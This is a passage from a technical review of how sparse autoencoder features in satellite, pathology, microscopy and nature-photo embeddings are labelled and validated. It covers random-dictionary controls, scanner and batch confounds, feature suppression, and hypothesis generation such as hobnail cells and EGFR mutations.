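The random dictionary is as specific as a trained one by the team's main count, and more of its features match at least one group (234, compared with 136 for Matryoshka). The trained SAEs track somewhat more map classes, but these figures come from single runs, and the original embedding tracks 151, more than any SAE. Only reconstruction clearly separates the trained SAEs from the random dictionary. On Tessera, the random dictionary left 47% of the variance unexplained, while BatchTopK left 8.4%.

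A short calculation shows why specificity comes from sparsity. Suppose a feature is active on a share $p$ of the pixels in a class and a share $q$ of the other pixels. AUROC counts a tie between two pixels as half. If two active pixels are equally likely to rank either way,

$$A = p(1-q) + \tfrac{1}{2}\big[pq + (1-p)(1-q)\big] = \tfrac{1}{2} + \tfrac{p-q}{2}$$

The first term covers pairs in which only the class pixel is active. The bracket covers pairs in which both pixels are active or both are zero. A feature that is active only inside the class has $q = 0$, so it must be active on at least 30% of the class ($p \geq 0.30$) to reach 0.65. A feature that is also active elsewhere must be active on more of the class.

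With 16 of 1,024 features active per pixel, an average feature is active on only 1.6% of pixels. If such a feature is active only on cropland, and cropland covers 20% of the sample, the feature covers 0.016 / 0.20 = 8% of the cropland. Its AUROC is then 0.54, so it counts as matching nothing. Even with no false positives, an average feature can pass the threshold only for classes that cover at most about 5% of the sample.

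The calculation doesn't use the directions in the dictionary, so it applies equally to random ones. It also predicts that even fewer features will match a group in sparser dictionaries. Benson and colleagues tested dictionaries with 4,096 entries and 16 active features on two other satellite encoders, OlmoEarth and MMEarth, where an average feature is active on 0.4% of inputs. In both trained and random dictionaries, between 98% and 100% of live features matched no group.

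An original embedding number has no such limit, because it has few ties, taking a different value on nearly every pixel. If its values follow a bell curve, it reaches 0.65 for any class whose average lies about 0.55 standard deviations from that of the other pixels. A single number can easily reach that score for a dozen overlapping groups.

The same formula changes how to interpret the average AUROC of 0.75. A feature that is active on half of a class and nowhere else scores exactly 0.75, so a feature's name can still be correct when its AUROC is modest. The share of the feature's active pixels that belong to the class would be a better check. To support the name, that share should be clearly higher than the class's share of the whole sample.

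### The same control in language models

Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, found much the same with language models. They tested SAEs with frozen random directions, SAEs with frozen random encoder weights, and SAEs whose directions could move only a limited distance from a random start. These baselines scored 0.87 on an automated test of interpretability, compared with 0.90 for fully trained SAEs. The gap in explained variance was also small (0.79 compared with 0.85).

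The limit on movement still leaves considerable room for learning. Each direction must keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its starting direction, but it can reach 0.6 with any direction perpendicular to that start. A good score for this baseline is therefore weaker evidence against learned features than a good score for fully frozen directions, the control Benson and colleagues used.

A dictionary can also reconstruct embeddings well without each entry corresponding to something on the ground. Korznikov and colleagues built artificial data from 3,200 known directions, some far more common than others. BatchTopK and Matryoshka SAEs explained about 71% of the variance but recovered only 7 to 9% of the directions, almost all of them common ones. The satellite SAEs explain 97% of the variance on AlphaEarth, so they may do better, but nobody knows the true directions there.

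Researchers can also randomise the model instead of the dictionary. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (2025) reports that several common SAE scores don't always separate a trained language model from one with random weights. A satellite encoder with random weights would be a useful control for map labels. Water looks different from forest in the raw measurements, and a random network would probably preserve some of that difference, so a few features might match "water" even if the encoder was never trained.

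### At what distance does a feature change?

Land classes form clusters, and neighbouring pixels usually resemble each other. A feature that responds to a single road differs from one that covers half a continent, even if both match the same number of map classes. Benson and colleagues therefore measured how quickly each feature changes with distance. For all pairs of pixels $s$ and $s'$ that lie $h$ metres apart, they calculated half the average squared difference in activation:

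$$\gamma(h) = \frac{1}{2\,|P_h|}\sum_{(s,s') \in P_h} \big(z(s) - z(s')\big)^2$$

$P_h$ is the set of pairs. Dividing $\gamma(h)$ by the feature's overall variance and subtracting the result from 1 gives the correlation between pixels at that distance. The correlation length is the shortest distance at which this correlation has fallen to about 0.37.

On AlphaEarth, the median correlation length was 1,240 km for the original numbers and 20 to 33 km for features of the trained SAEs. But features of the random dictionary had a median of 23 km, so the finer scale doesn't require learned directions either. A sparse feature is zero over most of the world, and its activation changes wherever it switches on or off.

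Some of the most important features still follow large regions. In the Matryoshka SAE, six features account for 40% of all squared activation. Their directions lie close to the leading principal components of AlphaEarth, which vary mainly between distant places. A name such as "boreal forest" may fit most of the pixels of one of these features and still describe little more than their location.

### Vegetation types or just regions?

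Most global maps have few forest classes, whereas ecologists distinguish many kinds of forest. If several SAE features each cover part of the "forest" class, they could suggest a finer division without any new labels. For this use, it matters whether the features represent types of forest or regions.

Benson and colleagues examined three hand-picked features that respond mainly to woody vegetation. For each, they took the 2,000 test patches with the highest average activation and compared them with maps of climate, biomes (broad ecological zones) and potential natural vegetation, which they had not used for labelling. For the first feature, 80% of the patches were in tropical rainforest climate, and the vegetation map predicted evergreen broadleaf forest on 1,999 of the 2,000. The second feature tended to respond to dry savanna and shrubland, with 39% of its patches in hot semi-arid climate.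 The third had 91% of its patches in subarctic and cool continental climates.

These figures are weaker evidence than they appear, because climate changes gradually across the globe, so any compact piece of the world's forest will mostly have one climate and one kind of natural vegetation. For example, a circle drawn around the central Amazon without using any data on trees would match "tropical rainforest" very well.

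In a stricter test, the team assigned each forest patch to whichever of up to six features was most active on it, relative to that feature's usual strength. They compared this division with 50 random divisions of the same patches into compact areas of matching sizes. The random divisions agreed with the maps about as well as the features did. After the team corrected for picking the best sub-type, the p-value was 0.14 for the vegetation map and 0.31 for the biome map.

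The random dictionary contained such features too. Its best ones had 98 to 99% of their top patches in the matching climates, compared with 93 to 96% for the best Matryoshka features. The learned dictionary looks better on maps of where the features are active. Its dry-savanna feature is active on several continents, while the random one is active in the Sahel but not in southern Africa, South America or Australia. The learned features also vary within a patch, whereas the random ones are active on almost every pixel of their top patches. Benson and colleagues judged this difference from the maps and didn't score it. Measuring how much of each climate zone a feature covers would test it properly, but field surveys would still be needed to show whether the features separate kinds of vegetation within a region.

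### Maps that record a change

Studying land that changes can avoid this problem, because its location stays the same. In *Earth embeddings are decomposable records of the land surface*, Young and Keshav (2026) used dated maps to label features of both encoders. In one Iowa tile, about 11 km across, they found a Tessera feature for corn. The US crop map labeled 91% of the pixels where the feature was active as corn, compared with 45% of pixels in the whole tile.

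Many farmers there alternate corn and soy. On pixels that the crop map records as corn in 2020 and soy in 2021, the share with an active corn feature fell from 82% to 5%, and the share with an active soy feature rose from 5% to 83%. Where corn grew in both years, the shares hardly changed. The features therefore can't encode only location, because each pixel's location was the same in both years.

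The corn feature matches its class much better than most features in the global dictionaries, probably in part because Young and Keshav train a separate dictionary for each region. An Iowa dictionary needs no entries for rainforest or tundra. Its corn feature is active on 40% of the tile, so it can easily cover more than 30% of a crop. One number from the original embedding separated the crops about as accurately when Young and Keshav tuned its threshold on each tile. The feature's advantage is that the same rule, active or inactive, works across tiles.

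For disturbances such as fires, they selected features by timing. They subtracted each feature's average activation on undisturbed land from its average on disturbed land in the same tile. A feature passed if this difference was large in the expected year or years, small in every earlier year, and at most half its peak from the third year after the event onward. For California's 2021 Dixie Fire, 32 of 1,024 features passed, and their average activation separated burned from unburned pixels with an AUROC of 0.914.

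Young and Keshav then tested such sets on events they had not used for selection, including fires, storms, logging and landslides on six continents. The sets peaked in the expected period for 85% of these events. In the western United States, the Dixie set correctly dated 89% of 207 other fires, while random sets of 32 features from the same dictionary typically dated 14% correctly. The evidence was weakest for Australian fires, where the selected set dated 62% correctly, compared with typically 37% for random sets, and some random sets did as well as the selected one.

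This control shows that an arbitrary group of learned features rarely dates fires. It doesn't show that the dictionary had to be learned, because nobody put a frozen dictionary of random directions through the same selection. A fire may shift many embeddings in a similar direction, and among 1,024 random directions in AlphaEarth's 64 dimensions, the closest to any given one typically has a cosine of about 0.41, according to Benson and colleagues. Some of these random directions might also pass the timing test. Selecting features from a frozen dictionary on one set of fires and testing them on others would show whether they do.

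The Dixie set carries the information about fire, whatever its origin. Removing it from the embeddings lowered the accuracy of a simple burn classifier by 19 percentage points, while removing random sets of the same size had almost no effect. Removing the Dixie set did not affect classifiers for slope direction or for trees versus grass.

The set is also more stable than its individual features, as with the Gleason features, so the name "burned land" belongs to the set more than to any one feature in it. When Young and Keshav retrained the dictionary from five seeds, the closest counterparts of individual features typically had a cosine similarity of only 0.63, while the average direction of the set had a similarity of 0.93 to 0.96.

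A dated map can also suggest a name that is too specific, such as "logging" for a feature that responds to any sudden loss of canopy. Storms, bark beetles and logging all remove the tree canopy, and the features selected for each are mostly the same. Even the features selected only for wind and beetle damage, or only for logging, didn't distinguish these causes in 309 matched pairs.

The choice of encoder affects which labels are possible. Young and Keshav found 15 features in Tessera for small fires after which the land recovered quickly, and none in AlphaEarth. But corn and soy were more than twice as far apart in AlphaEarth's embeddings, relative to the spread within each crop. They suspect these differences arise because the encoders treat time differently. The result is not evidence that text alignment helps or hurts, and they note that isolating the effect of a training objective would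 require models trained on the same data.

### Could satellite image-text models add names?

Maps contain only the classes their makers chose to include. An image-text model trained on aerial and satellite pictures could propose other names, such as "greenhouses" or "circular irrigated fields", for the many features that match no group. Benson and colleagues suggest that future work could use such models, including the conversational systems GeoChat and EarthGPT, to interpret and evaluate features. Neither they nor Young and Keshav used one to name features.

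A proposed name could be wrong because a photograph from a single day may not show why two fields with different harvest dates have different embeddings. The model might also recognise a region from its soil colour or field shapes and give a regional feature a plausible crop name.

Existing maps could help catch these mistakes. A sorting test like the one suggested for CT slices could use active and inactive pixels from the same patch and the same map class. The name "irrigated field" would then have to separate cropland where the feature is active from cropland a few hundred metres away where it is inactive, in the same region and climate. For a name that describes an event, such as "newly built greenhouse", the pictures could show the same place in two different years, with the feature active in only one of them.

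## Do labelled features describe the specimen or the equipment?

A satellite-image feature labelled as a crop can instead respond to the region. Similarly, features of tissue and cell images can respond to the equipment. Slide scanners differ in colour tint and sharpness, and laboratories differ in staining times and section thickness. Hospitals differ in all of these and in their mix of patients. In cell microscopy, the plates a laboratory processes together, called an experimental batch, share dyes, lighting and growing conditions.

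Training without labels does little to filter out traces of the equipment. DINOv2 learns to match two crops of the same tile. Both crops have the same tint, so encoding it helps to match them and to distinguish tiles from different scanners. Random colour changes during training can weaken this effect, but they don't imitate every difference between two machines. A masked autoencoder learns to reconstruct hidden patches, whose appearance depends on the lighting as well as the cells. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) may then give the tint its own feature, like any other recurring pattern.

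Such a feature can look biological if one machine scanned most of the diseased tissue. In an invented example, a collection has 500 slides with a disease and 500 without it. One feature responds only to the tint of scanner A. It is active on 90% of scanner A's slides and 10% of scanner B's, regardless of the tissue. The table shows the number of slides on which it is active.

| Invented slides | Scanner A | Scanner B | Both scanners |
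|---|---|---|---|
| With the disease | 405 of 450 | 5 of 50 | 410 of 500 (82%) |
| Without the disease | 90 of 100 | 40 of 400 | 130 of 500 (26%) |

Across the whole collection, the feature detects the disease with an AUROC of 0.78. Three-quarters of the slides on which it is active show the disease, so an expert looking at its strongest images might well name it after a sign of that disease. Within each scanner, however, the feature is equally common in slides with and without the disease. This comparison requires each scanner to have both kinds of slide. If scanner A had produced all the diseased slides and no others, no one could tell from the records whether the feature responds to the disease or the scanner, and someone would have to rescan the same tissue on a different scanner.

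### Features that follow an experimental batch

Apart from features for cell types, the most selective features in the microscopy tests by Donhauser and colleagues followed batches rather than genes. A linear classifier using the full embedding identified which of 272 batches an image came from with 87.8% balanced accuracy, while guessing would give about 0.4%. Eleven features had an average selectivity above 0.5 for at least one batch, 77 were above 0.2 and 243 were above 0.1. No feature exceeded 0.5 for any siRNA, CRISPR knockout or gene group.

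The dictionary contained these features even though the team had whitened the embeddings on untreated cells. Batch differences probably account for some of the variation among those cells, and whitening evens out that variation without removing it.

A feature that is selective for one batch may reflect the specimens rather than the equipment. The batch may contain an unusual set of treatments, or its cells may have grown more densely, and a feature that responds to either would also be selective for that batch. Donhauser and colleagues did find features for light leaks, which are an imaging fault. To narrow down the source of other batch features, a researcher could compare untreated cells of one type across batches. If a feature still differs between batches, it can't be responding to a treatment, but it could reflect how the cells grew.

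### The same biopsies on three scanners

Scanning one slide on several machines rules out the tissue as an explanation. Zafeiriou and colleagues tested their Gleason system, with its 69 named features, on a public collection of 339 prostate biopsies. The collection has a Leica, a Grundium and a Hamamatsu scan of every slide. On the 323 slides that the system could score from all three scans, they measured how well the grades agreed using quadratic weighted kappa:

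$$\kappa = 1 - \frac{\sum_{i,j}(i-j)^2\,O_{ij}}{\sum_{i,j}(i-j)^2\,E_{ij}}$$

$O_{ij}$ is the number of slides with grade $i$ on one scanner and grade $j$ on the other, and $E_{ij}$ is the number expected if the two sets of grades were unrelated. Kappa is 1 when all grades match and about 0 when they match only by chance. A difference of two grades counts four times as much as a difference of one.

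| Measure | Leica | Grundium | Hamamatsu |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement with the system's Leica grades (95% interval) | – | 0.872 (0.815–0.920) | 0.741 (0.653–0.816) |
| Agreement with pathologist 1 | 0.804 | 0.812 | 0.660 |
| Agreement with pathologist 2 | 0.746 | 0.795 | 0.634 |
| Named features' median share of activation in tumour | 0.38 | 0.38 | 0.31 |
| Average number of active features per token | 46.7 | 50.8 | 48.7 |
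| Median relative reconstruction error | 0.26 | 0.27 | 0.25 |

The Leica figures for the two pathologists include the 16 slides that failed on the Hamamatsu scanner, but these are too few to explain the drop. In one example, all three pathologists put a biopsy in the highest grade group. The system gave the same group on the Leica and Grundium scans but a lower one on the Hamamatsu scan.

The routine checks on the SAE would not have revealed the problem, because the SAE used about as many features per token on Hamamatsu scans as on the others and reconstructed the embeddings just as well. A network that used the original embeddings also lost accuracy on Hamamatsu scans, in slightly more of the comparisons than the sparse version did. Zafeiriou and colleagues therefore suspect that the loss arises before the SAE, which would mean it comes from the scan itself or the UNI2-h encoder.

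The fall from 0.38 to 0.31 suggests that a correctly named feature can still depend on the scanner. If the cribriform features respond more weakly to Hamamatsu scans, their map will show too little cribriform tissue there, even though their label is correct. The share is only an indirect measure of this, because the team calculated it on the tokens the system called tumour, and those differ between scanners. Comparing each feature's response at the same positions on the three scans would show how much it weakens.

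Zafeiriou and colleagues propose training the SAE on images from more scanners. This could help if UNI2-h still encodes the glands but in slightly different directions. It can't restore detail the encoder has lost.

### Removing scanner features before predicting relapse

Witte, Lennartz and colleagues (2026), in *EXPOSE*, used paired scans to find features tied to the acquisition domain, meaning the scanner and preparation method used to produce a set of images. The images showed small round samples of prostate tissue from patients who had had their prostates surgically removed, and the task was to predict which patients would relapse within five years. The encoder, H0-mini, is a compact version of H-optimus-0. It returns 768 numbers per patch, which an SAE expands to 3,840 features.

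For 8,141 samples, Witte and colleagues had one scan from an Aperio machine and one from a 3DHistech machine. They trained the SAE on both sets, averaged each feature's activation over all patches of a sample, and trained a linear classifier on these averages to tell the two scanners apart. Activations are never negative, so a feature with a large positive weight can only push the prediction toward 3DHistech. They set the features with the highest weights to zero and trained a second linear classifier on the rest to predict relapse, using only Aperio scans.

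They then tested it on held-out images from the two original domains and from four new ones. The table shows the AUROC for relapse, averaged over five training runs.

| Test images | Difference from the Aperio training images | Original embedding | All SAE features | 256 features removed | 3,500 features removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aperio | None | 0.682 | 0.692 | 0.694 | 0.692 |
| 3DHistech | Scanner | 0.686 | 0.694 | 0.698 | 0.691 |
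| **Mean, original domains** | | 0.684 | 0.693 | 0.696 | 0.692 |
| Second sample | Another region of the prostate | 0.654 | 0.655 | 0.658 | 0.677 |
| Thin sections | 1 µm thick instead of 2.5 µm | 0.605 | 0.578 | 0.578 | 0.586 |
| Thick sections | 10 µm thick | 0.582 | 0.584 | 0.584 | 0.596 |
| Long staining | 7.5 to 10 times longer in the dyes | 0.617 | 0.618 | 0.620 | 0.627 |
| **Mean, new domains** | | 0.614 | 0.609 | 0.610 | 0.622 |

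On the original domains, the best result was 0.012 above the original embedding. Most of this gain came from switching to SAE features; removing 256 of them added only about 0.0025, less than the spread between training runs. On the new domains, the SAE features alone did slightly worse than the embedding, and the average rose above the embedding's only when the team removed 3,000 or more of the 3,840 features.

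Among the new domains, removing 3,500 features helped most where the equipment had not changed. The second samples were prepared with the same section thickness and staining times as the training images and scanned on the same scanner, and their AUROC rose by 0.024. On the other three sets, the average rose only from 0.601 to 0.603, and thin sections did worse than with the original embedding. Much of the improvement could simply come from giving the classifier 340 inputs instead of 3,840, which makes it less able to fit chance patterns in its training samples. Removing 3,500 random features would test that, but Witte and colleagues report random removals only for a separate index of robustness. They also found that 3,500 worked best out of 13 settings on these same test images, so the result is probably somewhat optimistic.

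It is also doubtful that the remaining 340 features are independent of the scanner. Removing the features with the highest weights leaves those with the lowest, which should include the strongest predictors of the Aperio scanner. Witte and colleagues also ranked features by absolute weight, which leaves the 340 least predictive of either scanner. On Aperio validation images, these reached an AUROC of 0.688, compared with 0.714 for the other set. Features that help predict relapse may therefore overlap with those that differ between scanners, or many features with weights near zero may be rarely active and carry little information of any kind.

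The robustness index gives clearer evidence that the method finds scanner information. It compares each image with its 20 nearest neighbours in the space of features. For two outcomes and two scanners, it reduces to

$$\mathrm{DoRI} = 2\,(\bar{y} - \bar{d})$$

where $\bar{y}$ is the average share of neighbours with the same relapse outcome and $\bar{d}$ the average share from the same scanner. If 60% of neighbours share the outcome and 80% share the scanner, the index is −0.4. It rose as the team removed features with high scanner weights, while removing random features made little difference until they had removed about a thousand. But the index also rises when $\bar{d}$ falls and $\bar{y}$ stays the same, so a higher value doesn't show that the features represent the disease any better.

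### Switching off tissue folds

A fold in the tissue is easier to identify than a scanner's tint because people can see it. In the PICASSO study, Kim and colleagues labelled 1,000 tiles with artefacts and 1,000 clean ones, and trained a classifier on the SAE features with a penalty that pushes most weights to zero. They then generated images with each remaining feature raised or lowered, and kept five that clearly controlled folds. Setting the two dominant ones to zero removed the fold from more than 80% of 100 test images, judging by images generated from the changed embeddings. These images can't show what the fold had hidden, so the tissue in its place is partly invented.

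To test whether this could repair a bad classifier, the team trained a tumour detector on deliberately biased data in which folds were associated with normal tissue, then tested it on data in which folds were associated with tumours. The detector's sensitivity (the share of tumour images it recognised), averaged over ten splits of the data, was 0.990 on validation images with the training bias but only 0.612 on the reversed test data. Switching off the fold features at test time raised the test sensitivity to 0.950 without retraining.

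The recovery is large, but sensitivity alone is a weak test here. In the biased training data, an image without a fold was usually a tumour. A detector that had learned only this rule would call every image a tumour once the folds were gone, giving it a sensitivity of 1. The actual detector had learned more, since it still recognised 61% of tumours when folds wrongly suggested normal tissue. The share of normal images it classified correctly after the change would show how much of the recovery comes from recognising tumour tissue.

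### When suppression removes biology

A diagnosis shouldn't depend on a fold or a light leak, so features that respond only to these are good candidates for removal. Scanner features are harder to judge. Witte and colleagues looked at the images that most strongly activated their scanner features and found that the features often responded to similar or identical tissue regions on both machines, and some also responded to the background. A feature like this probably describes real tissue that shows up more strongly on one scanner. Setting it to zero removes the tissue information along with the difference between the machines.

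If a feature responds to both the tissue and the machine, correcting it may be better than removing it. For example, if paired scans show that its activation is consistently 20% lower on one machine, dividing the activation by 0.8 for that machine's images would remove the difference and keep the information about tissue. This wouldn't work for a feature that is active on only one machine, which is a better candidate for removal.

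The risk is greater when researchers look for features that identify a hospital. Suppose a cancer centre treats most of a region's patients with cribriform tumours. A classifier trained to recognise the centre's slides would give the cribriform features high weights, and suppressing them would remove a sign that pathologists need for grading. Paired scans avoid this because both images show the same tissue. Researchers can test a laboratory's staining similarly by sending it neighbouring sections from the same tissue block, but they can't exchange one hospital's patients for another's.

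Before permanently suppressing features, researchers should check what else the suppression changes. For prostate tissue, they could measure how well the features still in use detect each type of outlined gland, within each hospital, before and after the suppression. If detection of cribriform glands falls much more than it does after removing random features of similar activity, the suppression has removed biological information.

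### What equipment records can add to a name

Knowing which scanner produced each image can show that a proposed description of a feature is wrong, though it can't describe the tissue itself. Such errors are hard to catch with the other sources of labels. Captions usually describe the tissue rather than the scanner, so a pathology image-text model may have no phrase for a scanner's tint. Pathologists learn to look past small differences in colour, so they may not notice when the images that most strongly activate a feature all come from one scanner.

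Laboratories often already record the scanner model, the staining date or the plate number. Before an expert names a feature, a researcher can use these records to calculate how well its activation separates two scanners among slides with the same diagnosis. In the invented example, the tint feature would separate the scanners with an AUROC of 0.90 in both diagnostic groups, which would be a good reason not to name it after the disease. If a feature describes tissue but varies with the scanner, its label could list the scanners it has been tested on.

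This check can only find differences that someone has recorded and that vary within the collection. The scanner features in *EXPOSE* came from only two machines, and Witte and colleagues suggest that thin sections may differ in ways those features don't capture. Finding features that depend on thickness would require cutting the same tissue at several thicknesses.

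## Can a feature that has no name lead to a finding?

A feature can pass the scanner check and still match no phrase, outline, experimental record or map class. It may be noise, or a familiar pattern that these sources leave out. It may also respond to something nobody has described, which is what researchers hope to find when they use an encoder to learn new biology.

Getting from such a feature to a finding takes four steps. A dictionary has thousands of unnamed features, so researchers first look for those that correlate with an outcome they care about, such as a mutation. A specialist then describes what the feature responds to. The pattern doesn't need a standard term, because a colleague can look for it on other slides from a phrase such as "gland cells with long, tapered tips". Researchers next check specimens from elsewhere, since the association could have arisen by chance or from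 some peculiarity of the first collection. The forest features in satellite embeddings failed at this stage, matching vegetation maps about as well as random compact regions did. Finally, researchers can test causation with an experiment, for example by introducing the mutation into cultured tissue to see whether the pattern appears. The adherens junctions feature already came from an experiment, but a feature found in patients' tissue starts with only an association.

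### Recovering known concepts without their labels

Researchers can only score whether a method recovers a concept if they already know the concept. In *Towards Open-Ended Visual Scientific Discovery with Sparse Autoencoders*, Beattie, Stevens and colleagues (2025) therefore withheld the labels of known concepts and checked whether an SAE still found them. They describe this as validating an instrument, and leave the discovery of unknown phenomena to future work.

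They trained SAEs with 16,384 features on DINOv3's patch embeddings of ImageNet photographs. The concepts to recover came from ADE20K, a collection of scenes in which people have outlined objects such as persons and toilets. For each class, the team tried every feature on its own as a predictor of which patches belong to the class, and scored the best one by

$$R = 1 - \frac{\mathcal{L}}{\mathcal{L}_\pi}$$

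Here $\mathcal{L}$ is the prediction error and $\mathcal{L}_\pi$ is the error from always predicting the class's overall frequency. A useless feature scores 0 and a perfect one scores 1. The table also gives average precision (the area under the precision-recall curve), the share of a feature's 16 strongest patches that show the class, and the share of classes for which some feature reaches an average precision of 0.3. SemiNMF is an older method that, like an SAE, adds up directions with positive weights.

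| Method | Active entries per patch | $R$ | Average precision | Purity of top 16 | Classes recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| k-means clustering | 1 | 0.001 | 0.031 | 0.795 | 2.6% |
| Principal components | 256 | 0.259 | 0.093 | 0.612 | 7.9% |
| SemiNMF | 256 | 0.209 | 0.088 | 0.696 | 7.9% |
| SAE with a penalty on activation | 379 | 0.441 | 0.224 | 0.748 | 26.4% |
| Matryoshka SAE with TopK | 64 | 0.479 | 0.389 | 0.788 | 57.6% |

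The SAEs recovered many more classes than the other methods. Part of their lead over principal components may arise because the search for the best match to each class covered 16,384 SAE features but only 256 components. The comparison doesn't include a frozen random dictionary of the same size as the SAEs, which would have shown how much of the lead came from the larger search.

The k-means clusters had the purest top 16 patches of any method, yet they recovered almost no classes because each cluster covered only a tiny part of a class. Someone naming features from panels of sixteen patches could miss this problem, since a k-means panel would have looked as clean as one from the best SAE.

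The same kind of SAE recovered only 9.2% of the classes with Perception Encoder, which learned from images and text. Beattie and colleagues suggest that training without text produces embeddings that are easier to separate into features. The two models also differ in other ways, so comparing them can't establish this.

The test withheld only the labels. ImageNet's photographs contain plenty of people, so the SAE could learn a "person" feature from them. The team did use the labels to pick the best feature for each class, so the scores show that the dictionary contains a matching feature, but a researcher without labels would still have to find it.

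On photographs of fish, an SAE trained on 56,300 images recovered seven of ten body parts that biologists had outlined on separate images. The examples shown include features for the head, dorsal fin and eye. Parts that appear in more patches were easier to recover. This is discouraging for discovery, because a pattern that specialists have overlooked may well be rare.

### Ranking features by a question

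The butterfly test comes closer to real use. *Heliconius erato* and *Heliconius melpomene* have evolved nearly identical wings, and biologists have spent decades working out small differences between them. Beattie and colleagues trained SAEs on 24,800 images and ranked the features by how well they separated the two species, in three pairs of lookalike subspecies. For each image they took a feature's highest activation on any patch, then computed

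$$\text{score} = 2\,\lvert \mathrm{AUROC} - 0.5 \rvert$$

A feature scores close to 1 if it is nearly always stronger in one species, whichever species that is. The ranking uses only the subspecies labels, and nobody has to specify in advance which part of the wing to examine.

A co-author who specialises in these wing patterns examined the five highest-ranked features for each pair. In all three pairs, the top feature matched a known diagnostic trait: the fringe of the hindwing, the shape of its rays, or the position of the red patch on the forewing. Three to five of the top five features in each pair matched such a trait. The ranking also exposed a small labelling error in the collection, because the *melpomene* image that most strongly activated the ray feature was actually of an *erato*.

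By these percentages, two to four of the fifteen features matched no known trait. These features could lead to a discovery if they mark an undescribed difference between the species, but they could instead mark a difference in how collectors mounted and photographed the specimens. Testing them on butterflies from another museum would help distinguish these explanations and take the method beyond rediscovering known traits.

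### Hobnail cells and EGFR mutations

In the PICASSO study, Kim and colleagues report that hobnail cells are a "previously unrecognized biomarker" of EGFR mutations in lung adenocarcinoma. Hobnail cells line a gland and bulge into its hollow centre, like the heads of nails in a boot sole. Patients with these mutations may benefit from drugs that block the EGFR protein.

The team trained a classifier to predict the mutation from slides in The Cancer Genome Atlas (TCGA), then ranked the SAE features by their influence on its predictions. The top two, the whole-gland and gland-lining features, both showed hobnail cells. Across 530 TCGA patients, the whole-gland feature correlated with the mutation at 0.189 and the gland-lining feature at 0.330. They account for about 4% and 11% of the variation in mutation status, so neither could replace a genetic test.

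Kim and colleagues chose the features with a classifier trained on TCGA patients and also measured the association in TCGA patients, so the correlations are probably too high. Chance is also a bigger concern than it appears from the small p-values. With 530 patients, the strongest correlation among 10,000 features unrelated to the mutation would typically be about 0.17. The whole-gland feature's correlation is barely above that, while the gland-lining feature's is far above it. Kim and colleagues did not test this association in an outside cohort, and they write in their discussion that such a test is needed.

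PICASSO rediscovered this association, which pathologists had described at least sixteen years earlier. A review of published studies, *Is the epidermal growth factor receptor status in lung cancers reflected in clinicopathologic features?* (2010), named the hobnail cell type as a good predictor of EGFR mutations. *Relationship between histopathologic characteristics and epidermal growth factor receptor mutation* (2015) found the same association in 72 surgically removed lung adenocarcinomas, 35 of which had the mutation.

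This makes the result less novel but more credible. The sign that pathologists found by looking at cells also appeared when an SAE decomposed embeddings from different patients. The older work also suggests other explanations for the correlation. In the 2015 study, EGFR mutations were more common in women, in non-smokers and in tumours that had kept more of their normal structure. A feature that responds to well-formed glands of any kind might therefore also correlate with the mutation.

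### What the gene links add

Kim and colleagues compared the two features with gene activity at 7,505 spots on lung tissue. The whole-gland feature correlated with the activity of CXCR4 (0.45) and of EGFR itself (0.29), and its associated genes suggested T cells and other immune activity. The gland-lining feature correlated with the activity of ACE2 and PROX1 (both 0.41), and its associated genes suggested cell migration and membrane organisation.

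The team concludes that the mutation classifier relies on cells with disturbed polarity, which have lost the normal difference between their top and bottom. The genes for the gland-lining feature fit this conclusion reasonably well. The immune genes provide little evidence about polarity, but they fit the generated images, in which the whole-gland feature also changed the surrounding tissue.

All 7,505 spots come from two patients. If one patient had both more hobnail glands and more active CXCR4, pooling the spots could produce a correlation even if hobnail glands and CXCR4 activity were unrelated within each patient. Computing the correlations separately for each patient would show whether this happened. But two patients are too few to show how tumours with the mutation generally differ from those without it.

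In the lymph-node analysis, the feature for mixed tumour cells and lymphocytes also correlated with C2orf72, at 0.37. Kim and colleagues call this gene a candidate marker of metastatic breast cancer, but the paper they cite is about a different gene, C9orf72, and fat metabolism in the liver. The correlation may be real, but the citation doesn't support calling C2orf72 a candidate marker.

### Thirty-four hypotheses from SCOPE

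SCOPE reaches the description step without a specialist. After testing it on known tissue patterns, Lazard and colleagues applied it to 35 molecular classification tasks in TCGA and kept the 26 where the classifier's AUROC on held-out slides exceeded 0.6. SCOPE produced 34 written hypotheses about how tissue differs between the classes.

The threshold of 0.6 is low, because a classifier that had learned nothing would exceed it about one time in twelve on a test set with 20 slides of one class and 80 of the other. The 26 classifiers score between 0.611 and 0.969, so a pathologist with limited time should start with the hypotheses from the highest-scoring ones.

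Lazard and colleagues discuss one hypothesis in detail, for head and neck cancers caused by human papillomavirus (HPV), where the classifier reached 0.835. The description includes dark "basaloid" cells with little cytoplasm, arranged in solid nests, and many lymphocytes. Two other studies used different methods to explain HPV classifiers and found broadly similar patterns, one of basaloid cells and the other of lymphocytes. These findings partly support the hypothesis, but they come from other models, which may miss some of the same things.

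The description also compares the tissue to basal cell carcinoma, a skin cancer, and mentions scale crust on the surface, but these more specific claims have no such support. They may be further examples of SCOPE's most common error on known tissue patterns, which was naming features of the wrong organ.

Lazard and colleagues say that the hypotheses need validation outside the model that produced them. They propose that experts grade the named patterns on slides from new patients and test whether the grades are associated with the class. The hypotheses use ordinary pathology terms, so the experts could do this without SCOPE or the encoder. Experts can't grade an unnamed feature this way until someone has described it.

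### Are new findings new combinations of old words?

SCOPE can use only the 989 phrases in its concept bank. Lazard and colleagues argue that this leaves plenty of room for discovery, because pathologists already describe a vast range of diseases by combining standard terms such as "necrosis" and "inflammation". A new finding would be a new combination, and there are about 161 million ways to choose three of the 989 phrases.

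Hobnail cells, for example, had a name long before anyone trained a pathology encoder, and the finding was that they are associated with a particular mutation. Most of SCOPE's 34 hypotheses could also turn out to be new associations for features that already have names.

But a combination can't express a pattern that none of its parts describes. A truly new pattern could end up in SCOPE's unnamed remainder, and a reader of the written description would never learn of it.

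Part of the new pattern may even receive a wrong name. Suppose a bank has two phrases with directions $a = (1, 0, 0)$ and $c = (0, 1, 0)$, and the new pattern, which neither phrase describes, has direction $(0.6, 0, 0.8)$. Without the sparsity penalty, the closest reconstruction is $0.6\,a$, which leaves a remainder of $(0, 0, 0.8)$. If the classifier's weights point along the new pattern, phrase $a$ contributes 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36 to the log-odds and the remainder contributes 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64. The description would give $a$ as the reason for the prediction, although the classifier is responding to the new pattern.

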